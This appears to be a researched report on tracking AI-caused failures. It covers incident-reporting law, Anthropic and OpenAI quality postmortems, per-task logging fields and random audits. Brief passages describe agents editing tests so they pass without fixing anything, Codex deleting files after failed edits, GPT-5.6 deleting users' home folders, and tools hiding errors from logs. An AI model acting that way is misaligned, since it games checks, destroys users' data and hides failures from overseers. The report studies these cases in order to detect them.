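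Manufacturers set the thresholds themselves. Each documents how often it expects an incident to occur, how it will test for an increase and over what period, and then compares new events with that expectation. This gives the manufacturer a lot of influence over when it has to report. Suppose it sells 50,000 patches a quarter and 1 in 1,000 causes a rash. If it documents that rate, it expects 50 rashes, and a limit three standard deviations above that is about 71. If it documents 2 in 1,000, it expects 100 rashes and the limit is 130, so the true rate could double without the number of rashes crossing the limit.

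National authorities can assess a trend report themselves and order the manufacturer to act, but only after they receive one. A good baseline also requires good data. Lunde (2026) reports in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* that the FDA had authorized 1,357 AI devices by December 2025, but researchers had evaluated only three of them on outcomes such as death or hospital readmission.

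The main AI laws have no direct equivalent of Article 88:

| Law | What triggers a report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| EU Medical Device Regulation, Article 88 | a significant rise in incidents that are not serious, if it makes the risks unacceptable | none fixed in the article |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | a serious incident involving a high-risk AI system | 2 to 15 days |
| California's SB 53 | a critical safety incident involving one of the most powerful models | normally 15 days |
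| New York's RAISE Act | a similar critical safety incident | 72 hours |

Under the AI Act, serious incidents include deaths, serious harm to someone's health or property, and serious disruption of critical infrastructure. Article 72 requires providers of high-risk systems to collect and analyze data on how the systems perform after they go on sale. A provider could well discover a rise in minor failures this way, but the Act imposes no general duty to report it. Most coding tools aren't high-risk systems, so Article 72 doesn't apply to them.

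An amendment that took effect on July 27, 2026, also delayed the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or credit decisions, from August 2026 to December 2, 2027, as National Law Review reports. The rules for AI built into products such as medical devices will apply in 2028. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the new schedule covers sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter. Articles 72 and 73 are in a different chapter, so the amendment may not have formally delayed them. But the rules that define a high-risk system are in the delayed part, so the two articles may have little practical effect until those rules apply.

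Even major incidents may fall outside reporting rules. Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, was reportable under the Act, but that future incidents may not be.

The two state laws have even higher thresholds. SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers events such as losing control of a model when this results in death or injury. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. These thresholds make sense for laws meant to prevent catastrophes, but a model that made programming mistakes a quarter more common everywhere would not reach them.

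AI medical devices are the exception. Gleiss Lutz, a law firm, notes that EU lawmakers rejected a proposal to exempt them from much of the AI Act. Their manufacturers must therefore follow both the AI Act and the medical device rules, including Article 88.

### Should AI companies have to report trends?

The best argument for a reporting duty like Article 88 is that no single company can see the trend. Suppose 50 companies build products on the same model, and a flaw raises some minor failure from an average of 4 to 6 a month in each product. No company will have much to report, because a product that averages 4 failures a month will have 6 or more in about one month in five by chance. The total across all 50 products rises from 200 to 300 a month, which is almost certainly not chance, but somebody has to receive all 50 counts to see it. Companies also have little reason to volunteer figures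 that make their products look bad.

Article 88 leaves the analysis to each manufacturer, so copying it word for word wouldn't be enough for this purpose. The draft guidance contains a useful precedent. If a manufacturer traces a problem to a raw material, and another group of its devices uses the same material and shows the same problem, the manufacturer should add those devices to the same report. A shared AI model is much like a shared raw material, except that the products using it often belong to different companies.

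One serious objection to a reporting duty is that a model's developer usually knows how much people use it but not what went wrong afterward. A bank or shop that uses the model sees its own failures but often doesn't know what caused them. If only the developer had to report, it would mostly pass on customer complaints, which have all the biases of voluntary reports.

A reporting duty could also penalize companies that track failures honestly. A company that automatically records every small failure will find more increases than one that waits for complaints, and may look worse in public. If regulators investigate every trend report, companies will have a reason to count less carefully or to set high baselines that make increases look smaller.

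Statistical significance is also a poor trigger at the scale of popular AI models. A company with a billion requests a month and a 1% failure rate has 10 million failures, with a standard deviation of only about 3,100 if they are independent. A 0.1% increase in failures, or 10,000 more, would be highly significant but hardly matter to anyone, while a small company could have a 50% increase that isn't significant. Because developers replace models every few months, a change in the rate may also reflect a different product or harder tasks rather than lower quality.

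These objections are stronger against reporting increases than against reporting counts. A regulator could require large developers to submit the number of requests for each model version, and large users to submit the number of failures of a few well-defined types, along with the number of times each type could have occurred. It could then look for trends across companies itself and ask for an explanation only when an increase is big enough to matter. Companies wouldn't choose their own baselines, and a company that had improved its counting could say so alongside its figures. The regulator would have to keep much of the data confidential, and the cost would be hard to justify for small firms.

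Some pooling could also start without a law. *AI Morbidity and Mortality* (2026) proposes that hospitals review AI failures as they have long reviewed deaths and complications, and share anonymous case reports or contribute to registries. The reviews would include near misses and cases in which AI's role is "uncertain but plausible". The uncertain cases matter because an investigator at one hospital may be unable to tell whether AI caused a wrong entry, but there would be much less doubt if a registry showed the same wrong entry at 40 hospitals that all used the same model.

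## What AI deployments would need to record

To find out whether AI makes failures more common, a company needs a short record of every piece of work, including work that goes well. Twelve fields are enough to answer most of the important questions, and they cost very little to store. Existing standards cover only some of them. OpenTelemetry, a common telemetry standard, has fields for the AI model and its settings, but its AI fields don't cover who reviewed the work or whether it later failed. The EU AI Act requires logs only for high-risk systems and mostly doesn't specify what they should contain. Automatic records also miss many failures, so the company has to examine a random sample of finished work, and this review is the main expense.

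### Three bugs at Anthropic

In August 2025, some users of Anthropic's Claude models began to complain that the answers had got worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, published that September, attributes the problem to three bugs in the systems that run the models. The first bug appeared on August 5 and initially sent about 0.8% of requests for the model Sonnet 4 mistakenly to servers set up for much longer inputs, which gave worse answers. On August 29, a routine change in how Anthropic distributed traffic greatly increased that share, which peaked at 16% during one hour on August 31.

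The other two bugs began in late August. One occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions, or obvious errors into code. The other sometimes made the software exclude the most likely next word.

About 30% of the people who used Claude Code had at least one request go to the wrong kind of server. Misrouting a small share of requests can affect many people because each person makes so many. At a rate of 0.8%, someone who makes 50 requests has about a 33% chance of at least one misrouted request, if each is routed independently. These requests weren't independent, because once one had gone to the wrong server, the follow-ups usually went there too, so some people had constant trouble while others had none.

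This made the complaints hard to interpret. Early on, they looked like normal variation in user feedback. The bugs had different symptoms on different platforms, and engineers had no clear way to connect complaints with recent changes. When complaints jumped on August 29, the engineers didn't immediately suspect that day's traffic change. Privacy rules also limited their access to conversations that users hadn't submitted as feedback.

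Anthropic's own tests did not detect the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. A test that checks only the final answer gives full marks even if the model made and corrected mistakes along the way. Anthropic also admits it relied too heavily on noisy tests.

Recording which kind of server handled each request would have made the first bug much easier to find. Suppose 5% of answers are normally bad and the wrong server doubles this to 10%. If 0.8% of requests go to the wrong server, the overall rate rises only from 5% to 5.04%, and the company would need about 4.7 million rated answers from before the change and as many from after it to detect the rise. With the server recorded, it could compare the two kinds directly, using about 430 rated answers from each.

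Anthropic developed more sensitive tests and said it would run tests continuously on the live system. It also added a check for unexpected characters and promised better tools for investigating user feedback. Testing the live system makes sense, because a test on a correctly configured server would have missed the routing bug. But the tests need to cover each type of server separately. If test requests are routed the same way as users' requests, only 0.8% of them will reach the wrong server.

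### When the model's name stays the same

Anthropic had a similar problem in spring 2026. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, three separate changes made the coding agent worse between March 4 and April 20:

- To reduce delays, Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning from high to medium.
- A bug made the agent discard its earlier reasoning on every turn once a session had been idle for more than an hour, so it forgot why it was doing things.
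- A new instruction to keep answers short reduced the quality of the code.

Each change affected different users at different times. At first, neither tests nor use by Anthropic's staff reproduced the problems. Several reviews by people and software missed the bug, and two unrelated experiments made it hard to reproduce. The instruction had been tested for weeks before a broader set of tests found a 3% drop in performance.

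LeadDev's *How Anthropic’s silence fueled a Claude Code trust crisis* (2026) argues that developers need a signal during an incident, not an explanation weeks later. Some of them could have produced part of that signal themselves by recording the version of Claude Code and the reasoning setting as well as the model name, then comparing work done before and after each change. A customer who recorded only "Opus 4.6" couldn't have explained a rise in failures, because the affected models kept their names throughout. Anthropic now plans to release risky changes gradually, which also helps because the old and new versions run side by side.

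OpenAI had investigated similar complaints about its agent Codex a few months earlier. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) reports several small causes and no single large one. One was a bug that made answers switch language mid-sentence in fewer than 0.25% of sessions. The engineers first changed the feedback command so that they could trace a complaint to the exact hardware that had produced the answer. They also built statistical models of how many users kept using Codex from hour to hour, based on the AI model, software version, hardware type and other details of each request. The models and separate tests of each type of hardware pointed to slightly worse results on some older machines, which OpenAI then removed.

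Only the provider can do this kind of analysis, because customers don't know which machine answered them. Published figures are too coarse to help. OpenAI's *6.1 Sol Degraded Model Performance* (2026), a notice about a problem in October, mentions that the company's availability figures combine all models and types of error. But customers can store the identifier that comes with each answer. If the provider has kept records, it can use the identifier to look up other details, such as which machine produced the answer.

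### A record for each piece of work

The table shows a record for one change at the online shop and, for each field, the question the team can't answer without it.

| Field | Example | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier | change 48213 | Which piece of work led to this failure? |
| Time | November 3, 2:10 p.m. | Did failures rise before or after the team switched models? |
| Model and version | exact version, not just the product's name | Is the new model less reliable than the old one? |
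| Tool and settings | agent version, reasoning level, permissions, instructions | Did something other than the model change? |
| Autonomy | agent did the whole task from one request | Do agents fail more often when they work alone? |
| Type of task | bug fix, estimated at half a day | Is AI getting harder work than before? |
| Size | 40 lines in 3 files | Does AI write more code for the same task? |
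| Component | delivery dates | Is one part of the system behind the rise? |
| Review | one person, 12 minutes | Are more mistakes getting past reviewers? |
| Release | November 4, 9:30 a.m. | How long have users had to find a fault? |
| Reverts and fixes | fixed by change 48377 | What share of changes fail? |
| Incidents | incident 912 | How much harm do the failures do? |

Changes that people make without AI need the same record, with "none" as the model. The identifier has to stay with the work when someone combines several commits into one. The team should estimate a task's difficulty in advance, because a task that went badly may look harder in hindsight than it was.

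The last three fields are empty when the work is finished, and the team has to keep filling them in for months. It should record "none" when it has checked and found nothing, because a blank means that nobody has checked yet.

A deployment's settings are as important to record as its model. In July 2026, OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux, quoted by Willison (2026), described a handful of cases in which GPT-5.6 had deleted users' files. The model tried to set up a temporary folder and, in an ordinary mistake, deleted the user's home folder instead. This mistake happened most often when users had given Codex full access to the computer without a sandbox (a barrier that limits what a program can reach) or automatic review.

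To find out how much riskier sessions are without restrictions such as a sandbox, a company has to record the settings of every session, not only those that ended in an accident.

Keeping some raw data is also worthwhile, because nobody can foresee every field that will matter. *Core dump epidemiology* (Bronson, 2026) describes a series of crashes in one of OpenAI's data systems. Engineers spent days on single crashes without making progress, and searches of the ordinary logs missed some cases and picked up unrelated ones.

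The system had saved a snapshot of the program's state at each crash. The engineers had ChatGPT write a script that extracted the same few facts from every snapshot of the past year, and the crashes fell into two groups, one caused by a single faulty machine and the other by a bug that had been in a widely used software library for more than 18 years. While the engineers assumed a single cause, each explanation had seemed impossible because the other group's crashes contradicted it. The system now also logs the state of the processor at each crash, so engineers can recognize crashes like those from the faulty machine without a snapshot.

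### What ordinary logs leave out

To count the near misses before a finished change, the team also has to store how many tests failed before the agent succeeded, how many errors the agent corrected itself, and what people changed or rejected before they accepted the work. Counts and error types are enough for a chart. A record of whether the agent edited any tests is also useful, since editing a test can make it pass without fixing anything.

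A tool can hide a model's errors from the companies that use it by repairing them. *July 2026.2* (nezhar, 2026) summarizes a finding by the programmer Armin Ronacher that newer Claude models sometimes invent extra fields when they call the editing tool of Pi, a coding agent. The edit is usually right, but the call fails. Ronacher suspects that the models learned to do this because Claude Code, another coding agent, accepts and repairs many such calls. If so, a company that logs only whether Claude Code completed an edit would miss these errors, and they would seem new when it moved the same model to a stricter tool.

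Errors that an agent corrects aren't always harmless. When Codex writes a faulty edit, the software asks it to try again. Tibo mentions reports of the model giving up on the edit and deleting the file to rewrite it from scratch. That works unless something interrupts the agent after the deletion. Each failed edit can therefore lead to a worse failure, and the number of failed edits is the right denominator for estimating how often that happens.

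Human overrides are harder to interpret. A reviewer may rewrite a function because it is wrong or because she dislikes its style. Asking the reviewer to pick a reason with one click ("wrong", "risky" or "style") would separate these cases well enough to count them. The team should also log when someone stops an agent mid-task, because abandoned work leaves no finished change to attach a record to.

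### Auditing a random sample

Even a complete log contains only the failures that a person or an automated check caught. To estimate the rest, the team can audit a random sample of finished changes, much as the US inspector general did with patients' records. Experienced programmers who don't know whether AI helped write the code run it, compare it with the original request and check what happened to it later.

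The audit can correct the automatic counts for both changes wrongly flagged as failures and failures the software missed. Suppose software flags a change as failed if someone reverts it or links a fix or an incident to it. The team makes 6,000 AI-assisted changes and 4,000 human ones in one quarter. Auditors examine 100 flagged changes and 300 unflagged ones from each group.

| | AI-assisted | Human |
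|---|---|---|
| Changes | 6,000 | 4,000 |
| Flagged as failed | 240 (4.0%) | 200 (5.0%) |
| Real failures among 100 flagged changes | 80 | 90 |
| Failures among 300 unflagged changes | 12 | 6 |

The estimated number of failures is

flagged changes × share that really failed + unflagged changes × share that failed unnoticed

The corrected count for the AI-assisted changes is 240 × 0.80 + 5,760 × 0.04, or about 422, which is 7.0% of them. For the human changes it is 200 × 0.90 + 3,800 × 0.02, or 256, which is 6.4%. AI looks slightly worse than people after the correction, although it looked better in the automatic counts. This could happen if programmers often repair AI's mistakes in their next change without linking the repair to the original change.

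The corrected difference of 0.6 points has a margin of error of about 2.6 points, so the team still doesn't know which kind of change fails more often, but it does know that the apparent advantage of AI is unreliable. Nearly all of the uncertainty comes from the unflagged changes, where the auditors found only 18 failures. If four quarters give similar results, the margin for the year will be about 1.3 points.

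If each audit takes half an hour, 800 of them take 400 hours a quarter, or most of one person's working time. A team that can do only 100 audits should probably use them all on unflagged changes, though it will then detect only large differences.

Auditors also miss faults, and the team can estimate how many by planting faults in copies of old changes. If the auditors find 24 of 30 planted faults, they probably miss at least a fifth of real ones, since real faults may be subtler. These misses matter less when comparing AI with people, as long as the auditors miss the same share of faults in AI's changes as in people's.

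### What current standards cover

OpenTelemetry is a set of shared names and formats that lets different programs produce compatible telemetry. Its *Gen AI* lists fields for generative AI, including the model a program requested, the model that answered, the agent's version, many settings, and each tool call and its result. It also lists fields for evaluation scores, where a team could store audit results. The fields may still change. According to Wang (2026), the project moved them to a separate repository in June 2026, and by late August they were still marked as in development and had no official release.

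The table compares these fields with two other sources, a project's code history and the logs that the EU AI Act requires.

| Field | OpenTelemetry's AI fields | Code history | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifier | for each answer and conversation | for each commit | not specified |
| Time | yes | yes | for one kind of system |
| Model and version | yes | only if a label names them | not specified |
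| Tool and settings | many | no | not specified |
| Autonomy | no | no | not specified |
| Type of task | only the operation, such as "chat" | sometimes, in the message | not specified |
| Size | length of the text | yes | not specified |
| Component | no | yes | not specified |
| Review | no | often, in the pull request | for one kind of system |
| Release | no | sometimes | not specified |
| Reverts and fixes | no | partly | not specified |
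| Incidents | no | rarely | not specified |

OpenTelemetry covers how the AI produced the work, and the code history covers much of what happened to it afterward. The most useful single step for a programming team may be to store the conversation's identifier with each commit, so that software can join the two records. The team also has to define its own categories for the AI's degree of autonomy, because no standard will supply them.

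Code history often lacks any sign of AI use. Khosravani and Mockus found instructions for Claude in 21,078 public projects by April 2026, but only 63.6% of these also had commits with a trace of Claude. Developers on some of the other projects may have set Claude up but never used it, and those on the rest must have used it without leaving a record in any commit.

According to the European Commission's *Article 12*, the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime, so that what they did can be traced. These include events that help the provider monitor the system after it goes on sale. The article lists specific fields only for systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces. Those systems must log the start and end of each use, the database they searched, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the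 result. Providers of other high-risk systems have to work out which events are relevant.

Providers have to keep the logs under their control for at least six months, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*, and the European Commission's *Article 26* sets the same minimum for organizations that use the systems. Six months is too short to detect a rise. In the earlier example, 4% of changes had a known bug after six months and 7% after a year. A company that deleted its logs after six months would lose the record of the model, settings and review behind three of every seven of those bugs.

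Article 26 also requires organizations to assign competent people to oversee the system. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, warns that an organizational chart doesn't prove that anyone oversees it. Better evidence would be a named reviewer, a rule for when that person should step in, and a record of what happened when the system behaved abnormally. A team with good review and override fields would already have much of this evidence.

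None of these duties applies yet, because the 2026 amendment delayed them along with the other rules for high-risk systems. When they do apply, they won't cover most coding tools, so programming teams will need their own reasons to keep such records.

### The same record for clinical notes

The design also works outside programming. Suppose a clinic uses an AI tool that listens to consultations and drafts notes, which the doctor then corrects and signs. Each signed note is one opportunity. A failure is a signed note that needs correcting, such as one that gives the wrong dose or omits an allergy. An error that the doctor corrects before signing is a near miss.

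Most of the fields also apply to doctors' notes. The type of task might be a routine check-up or a first visit with several complaints, and the component might be the department. Signing the note counts as releasing it, and a later correction counts as a revert. The review field should include how long the doctor had the draft open, because a signature alone doesn't show that anyone read it.

To audit notes written with AI, a clinician would compare a random sample of signed notes with recordings of the consultations, because a reader can't tell from the note alone that an allergy was left out. Later corrections would be a poor measure on their own, since few people reread a note unless something goes wrong. Doctors also leave out allergies, so the clinic needs recordings of some consultations where the doctor wrote the note without AI, for comparison.

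The audit would also help explain changes in near misses. If doctors used to correct 30% of the drafts and now correct 15%, the tool may have improved or the doctors may have stopped reading carefully. The drafts are probably better if the audit finds as few errors in signed notes as before, but if it finds more, the clinic should worry that doctors are reading less carefully.

Recordings of patients are sensitive, so the clinic may want to delete most of them within days. It can select the audit sample first and keep only those recordings longer, with the patients' consent. Conversations with patients who refuse may differ from conversations with those who agree, so the clinic should record how many refuse.

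### Privacy and storage

The twelve fields leave out what people type and what the AI answers, which removes much of the privacy risk. OpenTelemetry warns that its message fields are likely to contain personal information. An older version of its rules, *Semantic Conventions for GenAI operations*, required any software that captured prompts and answers to let people turn that capture off.

But engineers sometimes need the text to find out what went wrong, as Anthropic's did. A reasonable compromise is to keep text only for the audit sample and for problems that users choose to report, and to delete it once the investigation is over. Deleting data can make later problems harder to solve, though. OpenAI's engineers could solve their crashes only because they had a year of snapshots of crashed programs, kept with no specific plan for using them. Such snapshots can also contain personal data,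 so a company has to weigh their possible future use against the privacy risk.

Storage is a minor problem for most teams. At 2 kilobytes per record, a company with 100,000 changes a week would produce about 10 gigabytes a year. A service with a billion requests a month would produce 2 terabytes a month, but it could keep records of all known failures and a random 1% of the other requests, counting each sampled request as 100. If 1% of requests failed, this would reduce the volume to about 40 gigabytes a month and still give accurate rates.

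### When people are judged by the numbers

Records of who reviewed what, how long they took, and how often their work failed also show how people do their jobs. Article 26 of the EU AI Act requires employers to inform workers before using a high-risk AI system on them at work. Even when workers know about the records, a manager could still use them to decide whom to fire, and staff who expect this will protect themselves.

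People can distort these records in many ways. A programmer can repair a fault without linking it to the change that caused it, describe an easy task as hard, or split one risky change into five safe-looking ones. A reviewer who would be blamed for slowing the team down can stop rejecting agents' work. If customers choose tools by the number of logged errors, vendors have a similar incentive to make their tools repair errors without logging them. Customers may benefit from the repairs, but they lose the record of these near misses.

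The usual reply is to separate data for learning from data for performance reviews. NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, collects their reports for the regulator that can punish them. A company could give the records to a small group outside the management chain, replace names with codes, and show managers only totals for groups of, say, ten or more people. People could still see their own figures.

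This protection has limits. In a team of four, everyone will know whose changes the totals refer to. A court or regulator may also demand the records, so a company can't promise complete confidentiality. Some patterns also require action, such as a reviewer approving every change within ten seconds. The company should decide in advance which few cases justify looking up a name, and tell staff.

A company also has good reasons to judge vendors, and it needs the data to do so. Random audits are much safer for this than automatic counts, provided that someone with no stake in the result draws the sample after the work is finished. Audits can also expose gaming. Suppose a company starts paying bonuses for low failure rates, and the automatic rate falls from 5% to 3% within two quarters. If audits still find that 7% of changes fail, as they did before the bonuses, the work hasn't become more reliable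 and people have stopped recording some failures.
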